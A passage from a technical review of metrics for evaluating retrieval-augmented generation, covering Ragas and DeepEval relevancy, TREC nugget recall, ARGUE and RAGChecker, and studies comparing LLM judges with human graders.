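| bge-large, trained on telecom text | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| llm-embedder | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| llm-embedder, trained on telecom text | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.24 |

When the system retrieved the right passage, the answers were about equally good in all four rows, with nearly the same factual correctness and a faithfulness of 0.91 each time, but relevancy ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. Retrieving the wrong passage lowered factual correctness by at least 0.50 but relevancy by no more than 0.05. The relevancy score therefore depended much more on the embedding model than on whether the system had found the right passage.

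Telecom training made both embedding models slightly better at retrieval but lowered the relevancy scores. A model trained on telecom probably separates questions that a general model would treat as nearly the same. If so, the lower scores may reflect finer distinctions, and a developer who upgraded the embedding model could wrongly conclude that the answers had become worse.

Another result fits the problem with short answers. After Roychowdhury and colleagues instruction-tuned the generator, factual correctness rose from 0.76 to 0.82 and the answers became much more similar to the experts' reference answers, but relevancy fell from 0.55 to 0.36. These scores used the telecom-trained version of bge-large. One plausible explanation is that the tuned generator wrote tersely, as the experts had, and left the judge too little text to reconstruct the questions. The tuned model may also have reconstructed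 the questions itself, which could account for part of the drop in relevancy.

### Reading an absolute score

A relevancy score of 0.86 therefore means little unless we know how the embedding model scores other texts. Roychowdhury and colleagues note that many embedding models give high similarities even to random sentences. Suppose unrelated questions average 0.75 with one model and 0.10 with another, while close paraphrases average 0.95 with both. A score of 0.86 is about halfway up the first model's useful range but close to the top of the second's. The possible range is even wider, because cosine similarity can be negative.

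Pass marks are just as hard to transfer. In the telecom study, a pass mark of 0.8 would probably have accepted most answers with llm-embedder and rejected nearly all of them with the telecom-trained bge-large. A developer can find a rough top and bottom for the scale by first scoring some good answers and some answers to unrelated questions. Comparisons between two systems need the same embedding model and judge for both. Answer style can still distort the comparison, since one system may restate the question in each answer while the other answers directly.

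### Evasive answers

The original formula could score a refusal higher than a real answer. For example, "I couldn't find when the Arlen Bridge opened or who designed it" repeats the whole question, so a judge could reconstruct the question almost perfectly from the refusal.

The Ragas library appears to have a safeguard against noncommittal answers, though its current documentation doesn't describe one. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents a reimplementation that follows the Ragas logic and copies its default instructions. For each question it writes, the judge also records whether the answer is noncommittal. If it flags the answer every time, the score becomes 0. GeneNetwork gives a similar prompt, which defines a noncommittal answer as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and lists "I don't know" as an example.

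This rule creates a sharp cut-off. If the judge flags an answer in two of its three attempts, the answer keeps its full average, perhaps 0.86. If the judge flags it in all three, the score drops to 0. An answer such as "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931, but I don't know who designed it" answers half the question and declines the other half, so it could keep its full average or score 0.

The rule also gives 0 to justified refusals, so developers need the refusal rate here too.

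Faithfulness scores are also inconsistent on refusals. Roychowdhury and colleagues show two telecom answers that both begin by saying that no answer was found. The judge gave one a faithfulness score of 0 and the other a 1. An expert who read the intermediate outputs found that the statements extracted from the refusal that scored 0 were correct, because the passage did not contain the answer, and that the judge's verdicts on them were wrong.

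### Labelling each statement

DeepEval avoids embeddings. According to DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy*, its documentation page, a language model extracts all the statements in the answer, and the same model then labels each one relevant or irrelevant to the question. The score is

answer relevancy = relevant statements ÷ all statements

For the Arlen answer, the statements about the year and the bridge's designer are relevant and the one about the railway station isn't, so the score is 2/3. This score is easier to interpret than a cosine because it is the fraction of statements that are relevant, and a developer can look up which statement the judge rejected.

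Direct labelling also works better for helpful answers that don't mirror the question. In the documentation's example, the question is "What if these shoes don't fit?" and the answer offers a full refund within 30 days. Someone who saw only the answer would probably guess that the question was about the refund policy. That guess mentions neither shoes nor fit, so the Ragas method might give the answer a mediocre score. A judge given the customer's question can recognise that a refund solves the problem.

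However, the DeepEval formula does not penalise omissions. "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931" contains one statement, which is relevant, and scores 1. Adding "Ingrid Moe designed it" would complete the answer without changing the score. The metric also counts caveats and introductory remarks as irrelevant statements if the judge doesn't think they address the question, so a medical answer that adds a sensible warning could score lower than one that leaves it out. Optimising a generator for this metric alone would favour short answers that stick to one part of the question.

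When DeepEval uses only its Jev model for this metric, it estimates whether every statement is relevant, whether the answer directly addresses the request, and how much of the answer is relevant. None of these estimates measures whether the answer covers every part of the question, although an answer that skips a part might score lower on directness.

A simpler variant has the judge rate the whole answer. TruLens, another open-source toolkit, uses a prompted judge for answer relevance (Snowflake, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics*, 2025). As a baseline, Es and colleagues gave ChatGPT a definition of relevance that mentioned incompleteness and had it score answers from 0 to 10. Their own method matched human preferences more often, though the ChatGPT of 2023 was a much weaker judge than current models. A direct rating can in principle account for omissions, but the judge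 has to identify them itself, and the score doesn't show which ones it found.

### Counting the facts an answer should contain

To measure coverage directly, the evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain before grading begins. Each item is called a nugget, a term dating from TREC's 2003 question-answering evaluations. For the Arlen question, the obvious nuggets are that the bridge opened in 1931 and that Ingrid Moe designed it. Nugget recall is the share of nuggets that appear in the answer. An answer with only the correct date scores 1/2, and so does an answer with the right designer but the wrong year, 1913.

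Writing these lists by hand takes a long time, especially for broad questions. The 2025 TREC RAG track used 105 of them, each several sentences long. In the example that Upadhyay and colleagues follow throughout their overview, a user wants to understand the societal impact of sport, including pay, inclusion, culture and business, and also how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes. The track used AutoNuggetizer, a system that automates both the writing and the matching of nuggets:

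1. Four language models each read the documents that have at least some connection to the question and write candidate nuggets.
2. GPT-4.1 merges the four lists and removes duplicates.
3. AutoNuggetizer labels a nugget "vital" if a full answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
4. GPT-4.1 receives an answer together with the list and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all.

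"Support" here means that the answer contains what the nugget requires, not that the passages back up the answer.

The track's main score for completeness uses only the vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial support:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully supported by the answer ÷ all vital nuggets

The sports example includes three vital nuggets. One answer fully supports the nugget about unequal and controversial pay. It only partially supports the other two, one about the Olympics and the World Cup fostering national pride and one about business interests shaping pay, media rights and management. Its strict vital recall is therefore 1/3. If partial support earned half credit, it would be 2/3. The strict rule rewards specific statements, since a vague sentence about sport bringing people together earns no credit for the nugget about national pride.

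Strict vital recall is a demanding standard. Among 20 entries that human assessors graded on 22 of the questions, the best scored 0.39. The 400-word limit on answers probably lowered scores, because it may not have left room to state every vital nugget in full.

For a second, more forgiving score, the track divides each question into subtopics and counts a subtopic as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. The best entry covered 70% of the subtopics. Together, the two scores suggest that this entry touched on most of what the user wanted but left out many specifics.

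The process can run without people, but TREC also used versions with human assessors, who rewrote unclear nuggets, split complicated ones and changed some of the vital and okay labels. In the most thorough version they also did the matching, which affected the scores considerably. On the same edited nuggets, the entry that human assessors scored at 0.39 received 0.48 when GPT-4.1 did the matching.

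Nugget recall does not penalize irrelevant or invented material. The Arlen answer has a recall of 1 whether or not it includes the railway station. A system could raise its recall by writing down everything it finds, which is one reason to cap answer length and report faithfulness alongside recall.

### Nuggets as questions with citations

ARGUE, a framework that Mayfield and colleagues proposed for grading long reports, checks both coverage and sources. It represents the required information as nuggets, which are question-and-answer pairs such as "When did the Arlen Bridge open?" and "1931". A judge's yes-or-no decisions about the report produce two scores. Nugget recall measures how much of the required information the report provides, and sentence precision measures how many of its sentences are properly supported by their citations.

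Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *DoGMaTiQ* why it is useful to write nuggets as questions. One document may give the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres. As statements, these would be two nuggets, and a report that gave one figure would seem to have missed the other. As a question with two acceptable answers, they form a single nugget. The evaluator can also specify whether a report must give all the acceptable answers or just one. For example, if two people had designed the Arlen Bridge, the evaluator could require both names.

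TREC's RAGTIME track, which covers reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, shows how much human work ARGUE can involve. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, describe four stages:

1. Assessors read documents that the competing systems retrieved or cited, mark the useful passages and translate the important facts into English.
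2. They decide which broad questions a good report should answer and write the nuggets from the facts that bear on them.
3. They check each sentence of a report against the documents it cites.
4. They match the sentences with the nuggets.

The fourth stage alone covered 24,399 sentences, of which 9,485 mentioned at least one nugget.

A nugget counts as covered only if the sentence that mentions it is fully supported by its citations. Suppose a report states that the Arlen Bridge opened in 1931 to Ingrid Moe's design but cites a document that gives only the date. Neither nugget counts as covered, because the assessors record that the sentence is partially supported but not which part is unsupported. Adding a second document for the designer wouldn't help, since every cited document must support the whole sentence. Both nuggets would count if the report stated them in two sentences, each citing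 a document that fully supports it. The rule therefore favours reports that state one fact at a time, as do the faithfulness metrics that give no partial credit.

The second stage is the hardest to automate well because it requires deciding what to leave out. In a trial run, language models wrote the nuggets from passages that assessors had marked and produced an average of 146 questions per report. In the main evaluation, people wrote them and averaged 16. The short reports were limited to 2,000 characters, perhaps 300 words, which is far too little to answer 146 questions. What belongs in a report also depends on the reader, and Lawrie and colleagues included 11 topics with two different descriptions of the person asking.

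Auto-ARGUE uses a language model to do the checking and matching. RAGTIME used it, with Llama 3 70B as the judge, to grade reports of up to 10,000 characters against nuggets written by people. DoGMaTiQ, a system by Li and colleagues, automates the writing of nuggets too. It first summarises each relevant document, because a model that works from the full text tends to pick details that matter only to that document. It then writes up to six question-and-answer pairs per summary, merges questions that mean the same thing and removes answers that look implausible beside the others. Finally, it ranks the questions by importance and keeps the top 20, which is close to the number that people write. One simple way to rank them, by how many documents mention the fact, would undervalue an essential fact that only one document reports.

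Whether people or models write them, these nuggets come from documents that a search system found. In RAGTIME, those were mainly documents that the competing systems ranked highly or cited in their reports. If every system missed an important document, its facts may never have become nuggets, in which case the reports wouldn't lose points for omitting them.

### Comparing claims with a reference answer

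RAGChecker, another evaluation toolkit, uses a complete reference answer in place of a list of nuggets. It splits both the system's answer and the reference into claims and checks each set against the other text:

precision = claims in the answer that the reference supports ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = claims in the reference that the answer supports ÷ all claims in the reference

Precision falls when the answer adds something wrong or unnecessary, and recall falls when it leaves something out. If the reference is "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931, and Ingrid Moe designed it", the answer that mentions the railway station has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. Changing the year in that answer to 1913 lowers precision to 1/3 and recall to 1/2.

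The factual correctness score in the telecom study is built on the same comparison. A single prompt has the judge sort statements into three lists: those in both texts, those only in the answer, and those only in the reference. Ragas combines the lists into an F1 score:

factual correctness = shared ÷ (shared + ½ × (only in the answer + only in the reference))

The original Arlen answer gets 2 ÷ (2 + ½ × 1), or 0.80, and the version with 1913 gets 1 ÷ (1 + ½ × 3), or 0.40. When Roychowdhury and colleagues inspected the lists, they found that the judge sometimes put statements in the wrong list, included irrelevant statements or left out relevant ones. They still recommended two scores for telecom questions, factual correctness and faithfulness.

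Ragas also has a score called answer correctness, a weighted average of factual correctness (0.75) and the embedding similarity between the answer and the reference (0.25). The second term brings back the problems of cosine similarity. In one telecom example, the judge found no extra or missing statements in the answer compared with the reference, yet answer correctness was only 0.926, which implies an embedding similarity of about 0.70.

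The next table compares the metrics on three answers to the Arlen question. The first is the original answer with the railway station, the second is the same answer with the year changed to 1913, and the third is "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931." The Ragas scores are the illustrative ones given above.

| Metric | What people usually supply | Original | Wrong year | Date only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
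| Ragas answer relevancy | nothing | 0.86 | about 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DeepEval answer relevancy | nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Strict vital recall | nuggets, or edits to a model's nuggets | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision against a reference | a reference answer | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Recall against a reference | a reference answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither relevancy metric detects the wrong year, and both give a higher score to the answer that leaves out the designer. Both errors lower the two recall scores, so recall alone doesn't show which error occurred. Precision does, because only a wrong fact lowers it.

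A reference answer takes less work to produce than a set of nuggets that assessors have sorted by importance, but scoring against it treats all its claims as equally necessary and penalizes true, useful information that its author left out. Even if Ingrid Moe did design the railway station, the claim would lower the answer's precision. This seldom matters for a narrow question with a settled answer. But two experts would write quite different references for a question as broad as the societal impact of sport, so an answer's precision would depend heavily on whose reference was used.

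## How well the scores agree with human graders

Developers usually defend an automatic score by citing a study in which it agreed with human graders. These studies differ in what people graded and differ greatly in how hard the cases were, so an agreement figure from one seldom applies to another. The best-known figures come from the Ragas paper, which used a fairly easy test.

### The WikiEval test

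Es and colleagues knew of no public dataset with human ratings of faithfulness, answer relevancy and context relevance, so they built one and called it WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, too recent for ChatGPT to have seen in training. ChatGPT wrote a question from the introduction of each page and then answered it with the introduction in its prompt. Each test pairs an original with a worse version:

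- For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered the question again without the page.
- For answer relevancy, ChatGPT followed an instruction to answer incompletely.
- For context relevance, Es and colleagues added sentences from other pages that link to the original one.

Two annotators picked the better item in each pair. Ragas then scored both items with a GPT-3.5 model, and a pair counted as correct if the annotators' choice got the higher score. For comparison, Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly, either to score each item from 0 to 10 or to pick the better one.

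| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, choice between the two | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

WikiEval's faithful and unfaithful answers differed sharply. Without the page, ChatGPT had no information about the event, so it could only guess, give a general answer or decline to answer. It is much easier to tell such an answer from one based on the page than to find a single unsupported claim in an otherwise sound answer, which is what developers usually need to do. The Arlen answer has one such claim, so it would probably be harder to judge than most answers in WikiEval.

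When one answer in a pair was deliberately incomplete, the annotators agreed with each other about 90% of the time, but Ragas's scores matched their choices only 78% of the time. Es and colleagues attribute the gap to the often very subtle differences between the answers. The formula's weakness on incomplete answers probably also contributed.

WikiEval's 50 pairs are too few to show that answer relevancy works better than context relevance. Answer relevancy's accuracy of 0.78 is compatible with a true value from about 0.65 to 0.87, and context relevance's 0.70 is compatible with one from about 0.56 to 0.81.

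ChatGPT wrote every answer, and a model from the same family graded them. This may not have distorted the comparison much, since any bias toward ChatGPT's style would have raised the scores of both answers in a pair. But the results are weak evidence of how the metrics would score text written by other models or by people.

*RAGXplain* (2025), which presents a system for turning evaluation scores into advice for developers, still cites all three figures as evidence of high agreement with people. The paper also reports a small check of its own judge on the WixQA benchmark. For answer relevancy, Kendall's tau with the human scores was 0.65 and the average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper presents the small error as evidence that disagreements were minor rather than systematic. The error shows that they were minor but doesn't rule out that they were systematic, because a judge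 that scored every answer 0.09 too high would have the same average error.

### Ninety-six business questions

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) reports a more realistic test from the telecoms company Orange, using a RAG system that answers questions in French about the company's business documents, with GPT-3.5 as the generator. Employees wrote 96 questions, with reference answers where the documents contained one. Two evaluators then graded the system's answers from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a factual, relevant answer with the right amount of detail, 2 meant a factual error and 1 meant an off-topic answer. The two evaluators' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85. Brabant compared the average of their scores with metrics from the toolkits Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik.

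The metrics for faithfulness and hallucination, which don't use the reference answer, correlated only weakly with the human scores. RAGChecker's metrics, which compare the answer claim by claim with the reference, correlated very strongly, especially recall. METEOR, an old metric based on matching words, also did surprisingly well. It uses the reference answer too, and on this dataset using the reference seems to have mattered more than grading with a language model.

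The evaluators graded overall quality, and the weak result for faithfulness shows that it is a poor substitute for that. An answer that accurately repeats an outdated or irrelevant document deserves full marks for faithfulness but a 1 or 2 on the evaluators' scale. The result doesn't show that the metrics are bad at detecting unsupported claims. Testing that would require people to grade how well the retrieved documents support each answer.

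One of the strong results is suspicious. RAGChecker's claim recall measures retrieval by the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the retrieved passages. It is calculated without the system's answer, yet it correlated with people's scores for that answer at close to 0.7. Good retrieval does lead to better answers, but a direct measure of retrieval, the share of the words in the human-selected source text that the system retrieved, correlated with the same scores at only 0.35. Brabant suggests that claim recall also reflects something besides retrieval, such as how easy the question is.

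### A metric can track easy questions

Brabant's worry applies to any study of a single system. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so a metric that measured only the ease of the question would correlate with human scores. It would also be useless for choosing between systems. In this invented example, the metric gives the same score to every answer to a question, whichever system wrote it:

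| Question | Metric, both systems | People, system A | People, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

The metric's correlation with human grades is 1 across system A's three answers and 1 across system B's three. It is still 0.93 across all six answers. Yet people prefer system A on every question, while the metric rates the two systems as equal.

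A high correlation on one system therefore can't prove that a metric measures answer quality. A low correlation is more informative, because a metric that doesn't match people's scores even with this help isn't measuring what they graded. Brabant uses the results to eliminate candidates. The estimates are also imprecise, since with 96 answers a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one from about 0.58 to 0.79.

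An older study, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Oro, Granata and colleagues, 2024), has the same limitation. Three annotators graded a GPT-4 Turbo system on 50 questions about books, 50 about films and 50 about Italian asset management. The study reports Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation applied to ranks instead of scores.

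| Ragas metric and judge | Books | Films | Italian finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevancy, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Answer relevancy, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Answer correctness, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Answer correctness uses a reference answer, and on the books and films it agreed with the human grades much more closely than answer relevancy did. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because the annotators gave one grade for correctness and relevance together, while answer relevancy ignores whether an answer is true. The stronger judge didn't help relevancy on books or films. But on the Italian documents, switching judges raised the correlation for correctness from 0.05 to 0.53, so a metric that works in one language and subject may need a different judge in another. Both judges are long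 out of date, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

Results also differ between studies because they treat refusals differently. Fifteen of Brabant's 96 questions had no answer in the documents, so the right response was "I don't know". *ragR* compares its version of the Ragas metrics with two annotators on 90 questions but leaves out unanswerable ones, because the metrics aren't designed to score refusals. That is a reasonable way to test the metrics on the answers they were designed to score, but it doesn't show how well they would agree with people in a service where users often ask about things the documents don't cover.

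### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing only answers to the same question can remove the effect of easy questions. For *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built eight systems from two retrievers and four generators, which gives 28 possible pairs. They took one question for each pair in each of ten subject areas, 280 in all. Two annotators judged which answer was better, and by how much, for correctness, completeness and overall quality.

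RAGChecker's scores correlated with people's overall preferences at about 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the best Ragas metric and 0.70 between the two annotators. RAGChecker therefore came fairly close to human agreement, in a test where differences in question difficulty could not inflate the correlation. However, it used a reference answer, and Ru and colleagues were testing their own metric.

Brabant describes two other options for studies with several systems. Researchers can calculate the correlation across systems for each question and average the results, or they can adjust each question's scores to a common scale before pooling them. According to two earlier studies that Brabant cites, the first option is better at separating good metrics from bad ones than correlating system averages. Both options require people to grade several answers to every question, which multiplies the amount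 of grading. Brabant recommends using at least two systems that resemble those the metric will later compare.

### When the metrics disagree with one another

*A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Neloy and Islam, 2026) ran 20 evaluation frameworks on the same 200 examples, each with a question, its passages and an answer. Correlations between pairs of frameworks ranged from -0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21. Frameworks that use a language model as judge formed a cluster with an average correlation of 0.55. When Neloy and Islam combined verdicts from the different clusters, 92.5% of the examples were contested and 6% got a unanimous verdict of faithful.

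Disagreement on this scale limits how accurate the frameworks can be as a group. Because a correlation behaves like the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores, two metrics that each correlate with the same human scores at *r* must have a correlation of at least 2*r*² − 1 with each other. If both correlated with human scores at 0.9, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. In a pair with the median correlation of 0.21, at most one metric can correlate with human scores above 0.78. Many developers who pick a framework because it is popular must therefore be getting scores that differ substantially from those people would give, or that measure something substantially different from what the developers think.

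But the disagreement doesn't show which frameworks are wrong. A pair at 0.21 could be one perfect metric and one poor one, two mediocre ones, or two good metrics for different things, such as faithfulness and correctness. The last explanation fits Neloy and Islam's conclusion that the frameworks don't measure a single shared quality.

RAGChecker's metrics were among the closest to human scores in Brabant's study, even though it belongs to a group of five outliers whose average correlation with one another is 0.01. An outlier can therefore be accurate. Agreement between metrics doesn't prove accuracy, because judges that share a model or a prompt style can make the same mistakes.

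### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The largest comparison of human and model judgments of support comes from the TREC 2024 RAG track, where Thakur and colleagues compared assessors' support labels with GPT-4o's for 45 submissions on 36 topics. On 22 topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, which produced another 4,165 labels.

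| Grader | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| People, editing GPT-4o's labels | 44% | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49% | 32% | 19% |

When human assessors labeled pairs from scratch, their labels matched GPT-4o's exactly in 56% of cases. The proportions in the table imply that chance would produce 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. In the most common serious disagreement, which occurred in 15% of all pairs, GPT-4o labeled the support partial and the assessor found none.

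Human graders and GPT-4o agreed much more closely on how to rank the submissions. Kendall's tau between their rankings was above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, in both conditions, so the two rankings ordered at most about 104 of the 990 pairs of submissions differently.

### The effect of seeing the model's label

Exact agreement rose to 72% (a kappa of about 0.57) when people edited GPT-4o's labels. People who see a proposed label tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring, so the higher figure is not a better estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy. Thakur and colleagues observe that the assessors were more likely to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake.

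Anchoring may not explain the whole rise. The two conditions covered different topics, and the 14 edited topics may have been easier. A proposed label can also make a tired assessor reread the passage and notice something, in which case the extra agreement is a real improvement. To separate these explanations, a study would need to give both groups of assessors the same pairs, ideally with some deliberately wrong labels mixed in.

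The assessors didn't accept all of GPT-4o's labels. They still chose "no support" far more often than GPT-4o did, and the share of pairs that GPT-4o called fully supported but people called unsupported was slightly higher with editing (6.3%) than without (5.9%). Most of the gain in agreement came from borderline cases involving partial support, where people are least sure and a suggestion is likely to have the most influence.

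Validating a judge against edited labels will therefore probably overstate how well it agrees with human graders. The same labels may still be good enough for grading submissions, where a consistent rule for borderline cases can matter more than independence.

### When the human label is wrong

Thakur and colleagues also checked a sample of 537 pairs that the assessor and GPT-4o had labelled differently. A second person and a second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, each labelled these pairs without seeing either verdict.

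| New grader and condition | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the first assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Second person, from-scratch pairs | 0.29 | -0.03 |
| Second person, edited pairs | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, from-scratch pairs | 0.60 | -0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, edited pairs | 0.46 | -0.06 |

The second person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor. On the from-scratch pairs, the second person's label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time, the first assessor's 31% of the time, and neither 18% of the time. The kappas are very low partly because the sample contains only disagreements, so a new label can match at most one of the two graders. Agreement over all the pairs would be much higher.

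GPT-4o and the first assessor agreed on 56% of the pairs and disagreed on 44%. The second person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disagreements. If that person would also have confirmed every label on which GPT-4o and the first assessor agreed, a rough estimate is that GPT-4o would match the second person on about 78% of all pairs (56% + 0.44 × 51%), and the first assessor would match on about 70%. Both figures are optimistic and rest on one person's judgment, but they suggest that GPT-4o was at least as good as a typical assessor at this task.

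Some of the human errors are oversights. An assessor found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages as 19. In the opposite error, an assessor marked a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the supporting information wasn't in the passage. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew.

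Other disagreements seem to be about the boundaries between labels. In the sample of disagreements, the first assessors had labelled 47% of the pairs as unsupported, both language models labelled about half as partially supported, and the second person labelled half as fully supported. Careful graders could read a passage the same way and still differ over whether one missing detail makes support partial.

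Llama's close agreement with GPT-4o is a reason not to use a second model to judge whether the first is right. The models may agree because both interpret the passages correctly, but it may equally be because both tend to choose the middle label. The second human grader's kappa with GPT-4o was much lower on the same pairs, which suggests that shared tendencies explain much of the agreement between the models.

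### What human agreement can validate

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this problem is general. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, which social scientists call convergent validity. This correlation supports the judge only if the human scores validly measure the quality in question. The paper cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions of basic criteria.

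Their main example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries that many researchers use to test judges. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Of three later papers that tested language models on these ratings, only one gave the model the original definition of fluency, and that one added a confused reference to "disfluency". The models used different scales, and none compared five summaries at once. A high correlation in such a test would show that the model's ratings and the annotators' ratings had something in common, but not necessarily that both measured fluency.

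Noisy human labels can make a metric look better as well as worse. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Elangovan and colleagues showing that correlations may be artificially inflated when people are very uncertain about their labels. Averaging human scores can also mislead. Brabant treats the correlation of 0.85 between the two evaluators as an estimate of the best a metric could achieve, but then compares the metrics with the evaluators' average, which is less noisy than either person's scores. If the two made independent errors of equal size, a perfect metric would correlate with the average at about 0.96, so a metric that exceeds 0.85 isn't necessarily better than a person.

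Human labels are still useful. If people consistently contradict a judge on clear cases, the judge is wrong, even if the labels on difficult cases are unreliable. But small differences in agreement, such as 0.80 for one judge and 0.83 for another, may reflect the annotators' habits more than the judges' accuracy.

### The 2025 tracks

In the following year's RAG track, with GPT-OSS 120B judging support, Upadhyay and colleagues again found strong agreement on the ranking of submissions and more scatter on individual questions. The model scored almost every entry higher than people did, but by different amounts, so a particular system's score could be far off despite the strong overall correlation. One entry's weighted recall rose only from 0.78 under human grading to 0.82 under the model's, while another's rose from 0.48 to 0.79, which lifted it from 17th place to 6th.

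Upadhyay and colleagues tested completeness scores by comparing a fully human process with three that automated different amounts of the work. Strict vital recall agreed best with the human scores when people had edited the nuggets and GPT-4.1 only matched them with the answers. Agreement was weaker when models wrote the nuggets without human editing, and weakest when models also decided which documents were relevant. Early errors evidently carry through to the final score.

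Even in the best of these versions, GPT-4.1 scored each of the 20 human-graded entries higher than people did, by 0.09 on average. The entries in first and second place also swapped. The pattern was less clear for subtopic coverage, where the ranking of systems agreed with people's slightly better when models wrote the nuggets than when people edited them. With only 20 entries, that difference could be chance.

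Agreement was lower at RAGTIME, where Lawrie and colleagues compared Auto-ARGUE with human grading of the short reports. Kendall's tau for the ranking of systems was 0.663 for sentence support, 0.549 for nugget coverage and 0.622 for the two combined in an F1 score.

Many of the disagreements about order involved systems with clearly different scores. Lawrie and colleagues also calculated a version of tau that reduces the penalty for swapping two systems with nearly equal scores. This version was lower than ordinary tau for all three measures, at 0.521, 0.417 and 0.496, whereas it would have been higher if most swaps had been between systems with nearly equal scores.

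People were again stricter than the judge. Auto-ARGUE gave one entry a sentence support score of 0.971, its highest in the track, while people gave it 0.475. Overly high support scores affect nugget coverage too, since a nugget counts only if its sentence is properly supported. This may be why Auto-ARGUE's F1 score, which counts support a second time, agreed with people's nugget coverage better (0.704) than Auto-ARGUE's own nugget coverage did.

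Some of the "human" labels in this comparison came from a model. Because of an error in assigning the work, assessors completed only 17,071 of the 25,032 support labels that the track needed, and GPT-5 Mini supplied the rest. On 1,000 pairs that people had also judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. When Lawrie and colleagues instead assumed that all the unlabeled citations were good, the ranking for sentence support had a tau of 0.48 with the published one, compared with 0.91 when they assumed that all were bad. Part of the gap between Auto-ARGUE and "human" grading may therefore come from the missing labels.

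### Why rankings agree better than single scores

In most of these comparisons, the judge is much better at ordering systems than at grading individual items.

| Comparison | Agreement on single items | Agreement on the ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2024, sentence support, from scratch | 56% exact, kappa about 0.33 | tau above 0.79 |
| RAGTIME 2025, sentence support | Pearson 0.440 per report | tau 0.663 |
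| RAGTIME 2025, nugget coverage | Pearson 0.604 per report | tau 0.549 |
| RAGTIME 2025, F1 | Pearson 0.607 per report | tau 0.622 |

The RAGTIME columns aren't directly comparable because they use different statistics, and tau is usually lower than the Pearson correlation for the same data. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a tau of 0.663 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.86, and 0.549 to about 0.76. With this conversion, agreement on systems is higher in every row.

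The main reason is averaging. Suppose system A's answers deserve scores 0.05 higher than system B's, and the judge's error on each answer is random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On one question, the judge has only a 55% chance of scoring A above B. With more questions, the judge grades each answer no more accurately, but its errors mostly cancel out in the average. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the chance of scoring A above B rises to about 88% with 100 questions and nearly 100% with 1,000.

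Errors in the same direction don't average out, but some of them leave the ranking of systems unchanged. If a judge model adds 0.1 to every answer's score, the systems still come out in the right order. Errors that favour one system over another are more serious because they can change the ranking. For example, a judge might give a system higher scores because its writing style makes claims easier to verify. Testing on more questions makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

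Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. In the 2025 support evaluation, human scores for weighted recall ranged from 0.03 to 0.84, and almost any sensible judge would rank the best entries above the worst. A developer choosing between two prompts for the same generator has to detect a much smaller difference. Tau computed across varied systems is weak evidence that a judge can do this, and agreement can fall sharply among the leading systems.

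Passage labels from the same track are an extreme case. On a five-point scale, the best automatic labels matched human labels for only 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. Another entry matched for 32% with a kappa of 0.00, so raw agreement barely distinguished the best labels from uninformative ones. Yet relevance labels from a group of models ranked the retrieval systems much as human labels did. The same two systems came first and second, with scores within about 0.02 of those based on human labels.

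### Matching the evidence to the use

*Choosing between systems* requires a judge that ranks systems as human graders do, tested on systems about as close in quality as the candidates. A judge that overrates every system equally is acceptable. The candidates should answer the same questions, so that none scores higher because it got easier ones.

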